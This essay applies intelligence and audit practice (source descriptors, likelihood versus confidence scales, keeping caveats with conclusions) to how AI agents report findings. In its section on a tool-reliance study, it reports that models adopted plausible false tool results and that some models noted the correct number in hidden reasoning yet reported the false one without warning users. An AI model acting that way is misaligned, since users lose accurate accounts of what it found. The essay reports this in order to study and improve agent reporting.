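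The directive lists the factors that a descriptor may cover. The right-hand column applies most of them to the plant.

| Factor | What an agent could write |
|---|---|
| Access | "The reporter quotes a union official and does not say that she visited the plant." |
| Motive and possible bias | "The union was in a pay dispute with the owner." |
| Age | "The article is from 3 May. I found nothing later." |
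| Validation | "The grid operator's figures also show a fall in demand." |
| Possible deception | "The owner might gain from a false report, because a shortage would raise prices." |
| Method of collection | "I read a machine translation of the article." |
| Expertise | "The official is an electrician and may not know the owner's plans." |

An agent shouldn't write all seven sentences about every source. ODNI asks for the factors that bear on a specific judgment, and for a note when the information is much older than the document that contains it. An annual report published in April, for example, may describe the plant as it was in December.

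Analysts must take descriptors of secret sources from the original reports. If they change one substantially, they have to say so and give a reason. This rule should stop "an untested informant" from turning into "a source with direct access" as a claim moves from one document to the next. It would not have been enough in Curveball's case, because nobody had added the doubts about him to the original reports.

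ODNI also "strongly" encourages a *source summary statement*, which describes the sources as a group. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses and identify which ones matter most to the main judgments and which meaningfully support or contradict each other. An analyst who followed this advice in 2002 would have had to write that the judgment on mobile laboratories depended mainly on one man whom no US agency had vetted. For the plant, an agent might write: "Everything I found about the closure date goes back to one newspaper article. The grid figures support the claim that the plant shut down but do not show whether the shutdown is permanent."

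The directive's citation rules help keep such statements honest. Analysts must add a citation wherever a specific judgment or a confidence level depends on a source, and they should cite the most original suitable source. They may not list further reading just to show how much research they did. An agent does this when it puts 40 links at the end of a report, which makes it hard for readers to find the two that mattered.

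If a source can change or disappear, such as a web page or a telephone call, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. An agent can save a copy of each web page as it reads it, so a reviewer can later check what the page contained. In an emergency, analysts may issue a report without full sourcing, but they must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

Written descriptors take time to write and read, software can't easily sort them, and two analysts may describe the same informant differently. Agencies also remove the sourcing before publication, so readers of public versions don't see the descriptors. But a descriptor gives readers reasons they can weigh against their own knowledge. A reader who knows that the pay dispute ended in April can discount that sentence, but couldn't adjust a C3 rating in the same way.

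### Citing open sources and AI output

Directive 206 covers public information but gives no specific instructions for tweets, commercial databases or AI output. ODNI added these in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The Federation of American Scientists lists no later version.

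The standard covers sellers of data who did not produce it. Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for analysts, explains that a citation to such a seller should state who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and how anyone has changed or enriched it. If an agent takes the plant's output from a commercial risk platform, for example, the platform may have copied the figure from the owner's press release, in which case the platform and the press release count as one source. If the agent can't find out where the platform got the figure, it should say so.

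Analysts must also describe any AI system that contributed to a report. The blogger Ervin Zubic, in *ICS 206–01: The New Standard Every OSINT Professional Must Know*, says to record the tool's name and version, its settings, where its training data came from and how well it performs. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for a company that sells such tools, reproduces a sample descriptor from the standard. The sample names an invented platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

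A prompt helps the reader see what the model was asked and might reveal a leading question, but it doesn't show whether the citations in the answer exist or support the text. Most users also can't judge a model from its training data, which its maker may not disclose. The most useful fact is often whether anybody checked the output against the original source. An agent that relies on another agent's summary could write, "A second model summarised the 90-page permit for me. I did not open the permit myself." The user then knows which document to check.

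### How agents treat a plausible false result

The tools in the study by Sethi and colleagues returned garbled or empty results, so a model could detect the failure by checking the output. A tool can also return a clean, believable answer that is false. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with false results from three kinds of tool: web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran the agent's code.

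The researchers changed only the part of each genuine result that mattered. An agent asked who the German chancellor is might get search results that named Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office. In a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they replaced the central idea with an older technique. In the arithmetic tests, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

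| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 418 factual questions | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | 300 arithmetic problems |
| Correct answers without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Runs that adopted the false content | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| The same, where the model could answer correctly without the tool | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The last row is stronger evidence than the third that agents trust tools too much. Agents use tools for things they don't know, so the third row alone doesn't prove it. The last row counts only items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a false search result.

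Models adopted false answers far less often when they were implausible. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6 per cent. In the arithmetic problems, models adopted 56.3 per cent of the false numbers that kept the right sign and 14.7 per cent of those with the wrong one. So agents apply some check, but it mainly catches errors that a user would also notice.

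Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of false calculations when their own tool returned them, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same number in the prompt. Adoption of false search results did not drop in this way. The difference for calculations may not be purely a matter of trust, because the two situations also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool to use.

In a further test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only a sub-agent could read. When one decisive sentence in the sub-agent's report was false, they chose the matching wrong answer 94.7 per cent of the time. Their reliance on the report was understandable, since they had no other evidence, but they should have told the user that the answer rested on another model's report.

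Such statements were rare. In the search and code tests, about 25,700 answers adopted false content, and 4.2 per cent of them included a warning to the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. The rate for the other models combined was 1.5 per cent.

Some of the models had detected the problem. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, including the part hidden from the user. In the arithmetic runs where these models adopted a false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of cases, and contained the correct number in 73 and 64 per cent. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 cases and the larger one in 12 of 173. The count of conflicts includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so it overstates serious doubts. But a model that writes down the correct number and then reports a different one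 omits information the user needs. Similarly, the CIA's argument over Curveball stayed inside the agency while the reports went out.

Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49 and 59 per cent of the plausible false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted 33 to 40 per cent. These estimates are rough because each model answered each question only once in each condition. All four models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026.

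### Instructions to verify and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues then tried three short instructions on six of the models. The table shows how often they adopted plausible false content.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know and with the task | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with further tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
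| Report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare looks best for search and summaries, but it also made models reject good evidence. When the search results were correct, it lowered average accuracy from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent, and one Qwen model's accuracy from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent. The instruction to verify barely lowered accuracy, so it is the safer default, although agents still adopted most of the false search results.

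Verification had little chance of working in this test, because a repeated calculation came back with the same error factor, the sub-agent returned the same summary again, and the researchers altered the results of new searches too. The McKesson & Robbins auditors had the same problem when they collected more and more letters from the same forgers. It might be better to instruct the agent to use a different kind of source, or to test the tool on a question with a known answer. For example, an agent that asked the code tool to print the number 2 would have seen at once that the tool was faulty.

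The researchers also labelled the false search results and told the models to take the labels into account. The label "low" reliability reduced average adoption of the false results from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent, while "high" left it at 74.9 per cent. A numerical score of 0.10 reduced it slightly less than "low" did, to 71.5 per cent. The names of sources made little difference, with models adopting 72.2 per cent of the false results labelled Reuters and 71.1 per cent of those labelled X. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a statistically significant effect on average.

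A short label is therefore not an adequate substitute for a source descriptor, at least when the reader is a model. The test may understate how much labels can help, because every result in a search carried the same label, so the agent had no better-rated result to prefer. The test also did not measure whether a "low" label would make agents reject true information, because all the labelled results were altered. Developers should at least tell an agent what the labels mean and what to do about a low one, such as looking for a second source or repeating the label in the report.

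The researchers also tried four common methods of training three open-weight models to resist false results, with no more success. The largest drop in how often the models adopted false results was 6.1 percentage points, and it came with a 7.2-point drop in accuracy when the search results were correct. However, a simple statistical test of the models' internal activity just after the code tool replied separated false results from correct ones almost perfectly in all three.

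## Stating likelihood and confidence separately

After describing its sources, an agent still has to tell the user what it concludes from them. If it writes "The chemical plant has probably closed for good", the user learns how probable the agent thinks this is, but not how strong the evidence is. Intelligence analysts therefore state both separately. *Likelihood* is how probable the reporter thinks an event or claim is. *Analytic confidence* is how well founded that judgment is, given its sources, assumptions and gaps.

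### The same 70 per cent from 10 cases and from 1,000

Suppose one agent has tried a repair on 10 crashed servers and it worked on 7. Another agent has tried a different repair on 1,000 servers and it worked on 700. Both can estimate a 70 per cent chance that their repair will work on the next server, but the second agent has far more evidence for its estimate.

A 95 per cent confidence interval shows the difference. If many people drew samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true success rate. A common formula, Wilson's, uses the observed share p, the number of cases n and z = 1.96:

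(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| | 7 of 10 | 700 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated likelihood | 70% | 70% |
| 95% interval | 40% to 89% | 67% to 73% |
| Estimate after three more failures | 54% | 69.8% |

A user who must choose a repair immediately has little reason to prefer one over the other, but if the user can wait, they should test the first repair on more servers, because a few results could change the decision.

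The interval covers only random sampling error. If all 1,000 servers were the same model and the next one is a different model, the true chance could lie well outside 67 to 73 per cent. Analytic confidence should reflect such doubts, so it can be low even when the interval is narrow.

### The American and British scales

In Directive 203, ODNI gives analysts seven bands of likelihood, with a choice of two terms for each. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

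| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
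| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

An analyst would describe a 42 per cent chance as "unlikely" in an American report but as a "realistic possibility" in a British one, and the British phrase sounds more worrying. The British scale, unlike the American one, has gaps between the ranges its terms cover, so a British analyst who thinks the chance is 78 per cent has to round it up or down. The UK government prefers words to exact figures because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data and a figure such as 55 per cent could look too precise.

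In The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the American scale, and objects that it requires overly fine distinctions. The objection is fair near the ends of the scale, where the ranges are narrow, but "likely" covers 25 percentage points. The writer adds that analysts often use "likely" and "unlikely", which are both terms on the scale, so they may object mainly to the numbers.

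The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the plant will probably reopen" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader could think it means reopening is highly probable. An analyst could write instead: "The plant will probably reopen by June. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one interview with a union official."

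British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. For the plant, one way to reduce the uncertainty might be to ask the grid operator whether the owner has booked power for June.

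### Kent's table and the 1976 experiment

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates for much of the 1950s and 1960s, tried to give probability words fixed meanings. In 1951 he and his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

A similar misunderstanding arose before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. US military planners put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but their written report to President Kennedy described it only as a "fair chance". The general who wrote the report had meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

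Kent published his table in 1964, and *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reprints it. In the table, "almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take 6, "probable" meant 75, give or take 12, and "chances about even" meant 50, give or take 10. "Probably not" meant 30 per cent and "almost certainly not" meant 7. Kent called analysts who wanted numbers "mathematicians" and those who didn't "poets".

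In January 1976 the DIA tried having analysts add two ratings to their judgments, a percentage for likelihood and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. Senior Pentagon officials had complained about phrases such as "hostilities possibly will", and the agency's director wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

The DIA then asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but they showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. Because so few replied, the survey probably over-represents people who cared about the subject. In July the DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main report series.

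The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation for their end, but thinks the departure of their main supporters mattered most. A deputy secretary of defense who had pressed for them left in January 1977, and the DIA's director left seven months later. Interviews with 97 users and producers of intelligence that year found little demand for numbers. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. One analyst from the period also blamed poor training and the failure to track whether the judgments came true, which meant nobody could tell if "70 per cent" was accurate.

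### How readers take the words, and how good the forecasts are

Readers don't always follow a published scale. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested phrases from climate reports on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Agreement improved when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. An agent can do this by writing "likely (about 70 per cent)".

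Stating a likelihood also lets others check the forecaster's accuracy afterwards. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011, each with a numerical probability. In one, the unit gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

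The forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. A stricter measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The unit's average was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall rate at which such events happened would have scored 0.240.

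The forecasts were also fairly well *calibrated*, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The typical gap was 12.7 percentage points, and most of it came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes cut the gap to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10. They chose and tested this correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. It also changed 90 per cent to 100, and careful analysts should not claim certainty about the future.

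Some forecasts could not be scored normally. About a fifth of those with numbers were too vague to tell clearly whether the event had happened, and about 16 per cent of all forecasts used words such as "could" instead of a number. Treating the vague outcomes as partial or unknown raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good.

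A later study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, reached similar results for the 2,013 that used codable words such as "likely". It also found no evidence that analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

### Confidence levels without a shared definition

Mandel and Barnes scored only likelihoods. It is less clear whether readers can learn anything reliable from confidence levels. A National Intelligence University paper argues that the US intelligence agencies never settled what the levels mean. The paper covers information up to April 2019, and ODNI (2024) released it under freedom of information law.

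Kent did not discuss confidence in his 1964 article. The agencies used confidence levels only occasionally before the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which included confidence levels but didn't explain them. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence but didn't define the term. Agencies then wrote their own criteria. All the agencies put the most weight on source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The same evidence could therefore receive different ratings in different agencies, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

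Senior officials who read the reports also complained about sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence. Their complaints led to guidance in 2013 and then to the rule in the 2015 directive, but the university's researchers found that the confusion continued. They couldn't say whether to improve the guidance, rebuild the levels, replace them or leave them alone, and asked colleagues to vote. Their evidence comes from internal guidance, online discussions among analysts and complaints from readers, so it shows disagreement but doesn't measure how often anyone misread a report.

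They also give an example of a pairing that makes no sense: "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", stated with low confidence. Although likelihood and confidence are separate, an extreme likelihood needs strong evidence. If the server repair had worked on 10 servers out of 10, Wilson's interval would run from 72 to 100 per cent, so the evidence would be too thin for "almost certain". The repair would have to succeed 73 times in a row before the bottom of the interval reached 95 per cent.

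Some reports give a confidence level but no likelihood. In the blog post *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton, a professor of intelligence studies, takes an example from an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be technically capable of making enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Read literally, this presents the outcome as certain and the evidence for it as strong, but nobody can be certain about an event years away. Wheaton considers whether "confidence" might mean how sure the analysts felt, how probable the event was or how large their margin of error was, and finds that no single meaning fits the whole estimate.

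Since 2005 the National Intelligence Council, which produces these estimates, has explained its terms in a text box. According to the version Marchio reprints, high confidence generally means that the information is high-quality "and/or" that the nature of the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that there are serious concerns about the sources. These definitions are helpful, but "and/or" leaves room for disagreement over a judgment supported by one excellent source.

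### The CIA on the origin of COVID-19

In January 2025 the CIA announced that a research-related origin of the COVID pandemic was more likely than a natural one, and that it had low confidence in this judgment. It considered both explanations plausible. According to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*, the agency had no new intelligence and based its judgment on re-analysing what it already had about the spread of the virus, its properties and conditions in Chinese laboratories.

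The statement gave the likelihood and the confidence level in one sentence. Directive 203 forbids this in analysts' reports, though the rule may not cover a spokesperson's statement to the press. The statement also gave no probability band, so "more likely" could mean anything from slightly above even to nearly certain, if these are the only two explanations. A clearer version, with an invented percentage because the CIA published none, might be: "A research-related origin is more likely than a natural one, at about 60 per cent. We have low confidence in this because China has not cooperated and our reporting is incomplete."

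Low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the CIA's judgment, not that the CIA thought a laboratory origin improbable. Critics who dismissed the statement because of its low confidence misread it, as did supporters who treated it as a settled finding. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, criticised a newspaper headline for treating it as settled.

The US Energy Department had also favoured a laboratory leak with low confidence two years earlier. Outsiders can't see how much evidence the two agencies shared, so they can't tell how far one judgment supports the other. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released documents that she said show Anthony Fauci, a former senior US health official, influenced the intelligence assessments (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*,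 2026). Even if her allegation about how agencies reached their judgments is correct, it doesn't establish where the virus came from.

### The leaked assessment of the strikes on Iran

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" them. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency leaked within days. The Associated Press cited two people familiar with it who said the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025).

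According to Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025), the DIA called the assessment "preliminary, low confidence" and "not a final conclusion", and said it was still collecting intelligence. Such caution is normal after an air strike. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* reports that NATO pilots thought they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks in the 1999 Kosovo war. Months later, a team on the ground could confirm 93 hits and only 26 tanks completely destroyed.

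Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the low rating to discount the estimate. In Iran Watch's transcript, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, he correctly listed reasons for caution: the DIA had written the report about a day and a half after the strike, it had not consulted the other agencies, and the estimate had information gaps and "linchpin" assumptions on which everything else depended. But he also quoted the report's finding of likely severe damage to support his own view. If the evidence was too weak to support the estimate of a few months, readers needed a separate reason to trust the finding of severe damage.

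The previous day Hegseth had said that the damage was "far more likely severe, and obliterated" (OPB, 2025). Low confidence doesn't support a firmer judgment in the other direction, because the delay could be much longer than a few months, or shorter.

The CIA's director and Gabbard then cited new intelligence that key facilities were destroyed or severely damaged and would take years to rebuild. Just Security points out that they didn't disclose how confident the analysts were. They were also describing damage to the facilities rather than the delay to the whole programme. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* notes that Iran would not have to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon, so the sites could take years to replace even if the programme lost only months. Readers can't make much use of a stated likelihood or confidence level unless they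 know exactly which claim it applies to.

Public statements were no clearer nine months later. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2026, Gabbard called Iran's enrichment programme "obliterated" and reported no efforts to rebuild it, according to Hall and Schneid (2026). At the hearing, she said that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Roll Call (2026) judged the two versions contradictory. Neither quoted phrase includes a likelihood or a confidence level, so readers couldn't tell from them whether the evidence had changed or only the wording.

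### "High confidence" about Russia's aims in 2016

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election and had developed a clear preference for Donald Trump. All three also judged that Putin "aspired to help" Trump's chances, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this and the NSA had moderate confidence.

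The agencies disclosed the split, so readers knew that the NSA thought the evidence for one judgment was less solid than for the others. But like Wheaton's example, the judgment included no likelihood, so readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was 60 or 90 per cent probable.

In April 2020, the Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, published a bipartisan review of the assessment. The committee found that the agencies had made a coherent and well-constructed case that Russia had interfered, and judged that they had justified and properly presented their different confidence levels. Analysts told the committee that they had faced no political pressure to reach particular conclusions.

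In a review released in July 2025 by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, the agency's own analysis directorate concluded that the "aspired" judgment did not deserve the disputed rating of high confidence. The directorate criticised the rushed schedule, the tight restrictions on who could see the intelligence and the unusual involvement of agency heads. It didn't dispute the credibility of the secret CIA report that was central to the judgment, and it considered the assessment as a whole defensible.

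Later that month Gabbard declassified a 2020 report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee. The staff found most of the assessment's judgments on Russian activities sound, but argued that the claims about Putin's preference for Trump broke the analytic standards. They said the only classified support cited for "aspired" was an unclear sentence fragment in one report. Gabbard also released documents that she described as evidence that President Obama's officials had manufactured intelligence. A spokesman for Obama rejected the accusation. Some of the documents showed that, before the election, analysts had doubted that Russia was trying to change the result through cyberattacks on voting systems. Those doubts are compatible with the separate claim that Russia ran a campaign to influence voters.

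The reviews therefore disagree mainly about how strong the evidence was for Putin's aims, and much less about whether Russia interfered. The 2017 assessment defined high confidence as high-quality information from multiple sources. By that definition, the NSA's lower rating looks more suitable if the judgment rested mainly on one report. Those who favour the higher rating can cite further evidence in the assessment, such as favourable coverage of Trump in Russian state media and the release of material stolen from Democrats with no comparable campaign against Republicans. A list of the sources for each judgment, noting which were independent, would have been more informative than the choice between "high" and "moderate". Much of that information was secret, but an AI agent can usually disclose its sources.

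### What language models' confidence is worth

An AI model's stated confidence of 95 per cent is useful only if about 95 per cent of the answers given with that confidence are right. An answer produced with Moore's research prompt had a stated probability of 95 to 99 per cent and was right, but one answer can't show whether such figures are calibrated.

A related question is whether models decline to answer questions they would get wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

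| Model and setting | Results from | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

Some leading models guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer, while others almost always decline. A user can't judge from this rate how far to trust an answer, because the rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10, a rate of 60 per cent. Another answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 of the other 40, a rate of 10 per cent. The first model guesses at a higher rate but also gets more questions right, so the same share of each model's answers is wrong, 6.25 per cent (6 of 96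 and 4 of 64).

The test also doesn't compare stated probabilities with results. Two older OpenAI studies compared models' confidence with their accuracy. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the probabilities the model internally assigned to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later training that turned it into an assistant. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) found that several models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. Both studies are too old to describe current models, but anyone who runs an agent can repeat the second kind of test.

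An agent may be well calibrated on factual questions, such as the name of a capital city, and still misjudge whether its repair to a server will last. The tests by Yang and colleagues also showed that a model may notice a problem and not warn the user.

### What an agent can support

The evidence an agent has determines whether it should give a likelihood, a confidence level or neither.

| What the agent has | What it can state | Example |
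|---|---|---|
| A tested record of similar cases | A likelihood, with the number of cases | "This repair lasted a week on 184 of the last 200 servers, so it will very likely last on this one (92 per cent; 95 per cent interval 87 to 95)." |
| A set of sources but no record | A confidence level, with the reasons | "The plant shut down in May. I have moderate confidence in this, because the grid figures support the newspaper article but I found no statement from the owner." |
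| Neither | What it found and what is missing | "I found no reporting on whether the owner plans to sell the plant, so I can't estimate how likely a sale is." |

An agent can base a likelihood on a record of past cases only if somebody has checked the outcomes, preferably against evidence other than the agent's own reports, and has counted the failures and unfinished cases. The past cases should also resemble the new one. If most of the 200 servers ran an older operating system, the agent can keep its estimate of 92 per cent and add a second sentence: "I have only moderate confidence in this estimate, because the new server runs a later version." The old record may also be a poor guide if the agent's model or tools have changed.

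Forecasts of different one-off events can be scored together. Mandel and Barnes did this with 1,514 probabilities that analysts had given for events such as wars and alliances. An operator can build a similar record by storing each probability an agent gives and entering the outcome later. Until that record exists, a percentage the model produces by itself is an untested estimate, and the agent should label it as one if the user asks for a number.

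Confidence levels need written criteria, or each agent will apply its own, as the US agencies did. An operator might reserve "high" for claims where the agent has read the original records and two independent sources agree, and "low" for claims that depend on one unchecked source. The agent should list its sources beside the level so that the user can disagree with the rating. The criteria should not include the model's own unsupported judgment that an answer is right.

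Declining to estimate also has a drawback, because a user who has to decide today may prefer a rough forecast to none. If a user still wants an answer about the sale of the plant, the agent could say that it leans towards no sale because the owner has just borrowed money for new boilers. It could add that this is an untested guess and that a filing in the land register would change its estimate.

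## Keeping limitations attached to the conclusion

A carefully worded limitation on page four doesn't help a user who reads only page one. It can also disappear when someone copies the main finding into an email, or when a second agent shortens the report for a third. Auditors have rules about where a reservation goes, which make it hard to quote the opinion without the reservation. In 2002, officials in Washington and London published versions of their intelligence on Iraq that left out much of the caution.

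### Where auditors put a reservation

*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* requires an auditor who modifies an opinion to put it under the heading "Qualified Opinion", "Adverse Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion". The section on the reasons has a matching heading, such as "Basis for Qualified Opinion". An auditor who couldn't get evidence explains why in that section. The general reporting standard, as given in *Narrow Scope Amendments to ISA 700 (Revised) and ISA 260 (Revised)*, requires the section to come directly after the opinion.

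The PCAOB also wants the reason immediately after the opinion paragraph, but the heading in its model report is a neutral "Opinion on the Financial Statements". The warning is in the opinion sentence, which names the doubtful item (an investment in a foreign company) before giving the favourable conclusion. The international wording only has to refer to "the matter(s) described" in the next section. The international sentence, if quoted alone, therefore shows that there is an exception but not what it is, and a reader who skims the American headings gets no warning. An agent can easily combine the two approaches with a heading that gives the type of conclusion and a first sentence that names the exception.

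A US auditor can't rely on a note in the client's accounts to explain a scope limitation. But if the note already describes a known error, the PCAOB allows the auditor to shorten his own explanation and refer to the note. An agent's nearest equivalent to such a note is the run record or an appendix. "See the log for details" is acceptable for the particulars of a fault the agent has reported, but not as the only mention of a folder it couldn't open.

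A US intelligence estimate opens with *key judgments*, a summary of the main conclusions, and much of the detail and doubt comes later. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that many readers stop at the key judgments. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the key judgments stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA analyst admitted that this sentence should have included one of the caveats from the body of the text. Some of the caution was therefore already missing before anyone prepared a public version.

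### The American white paper

On 4 October 2002, three days after the classified estimate appeared, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons. Its key judgments came from the estimate, so the committee could compare the two line by line.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
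| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | "Probably" a few hundred tonnes |
| Undetected weapons work | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of it | "Baghdad hides large portions" of it |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see a nuclear purpose, but the Energy Department thinks it unlikely | Most specialists see a nuclear purpose, but "some" do not |
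| Unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological agents, with a footnote in which Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents, with no footnote |

The official in charge said "we judge" was removed because he didn't know whether the paper would name the intelligence agencies as its author, and if it didn't, "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the title "key judgments" made it clear that everything under it was an assessment. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. A white paper from 1998 shows that the drafters could have kept caveats without relying on "we". It used the word only once but kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

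Some deletions were more serious than others. The phrase "we judge" marks a sentence as an opinion without showing how good the evidence is, but the deleted words about the stockpile showed that the agencies had hardly any evidence. In another sentence, the drafters removed "we assess" and added "probably". In the estimate, the agencies assessed that Iraq had resumed making four named chemical agents. The white paper stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents, "probably including" those four. The doubt now covered only which agents Iraq was making, so counting the cautious words would not have revealed the change.

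Officials said they had left out the names of the dissenting agencies so that Iraq wouldn't learn which cover stories the Americans found believable. This is a weak explanation for the tubes, because the white paper mentioned their possible use in conventional weapons anyway. Readers might have given the doubt more weight if they had known it came from the Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts. Even the classified version's "most agencies" was misleading, because the four agencies that analysed intelligence from all sources were split two against two on the tubes. The majority came from adding two agencies that mainly collect intelligence.

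In the estimate, analysts expected Iraq to attempt biological attacks on the United States if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The white paper also left out this condition when it added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a sentence about what Iraq could do.

Keeping every caveat would not have made the estimate right. Several analysts told the committee that with more time they would have improved the wording but not changed their main conclusions.

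### The British dossier

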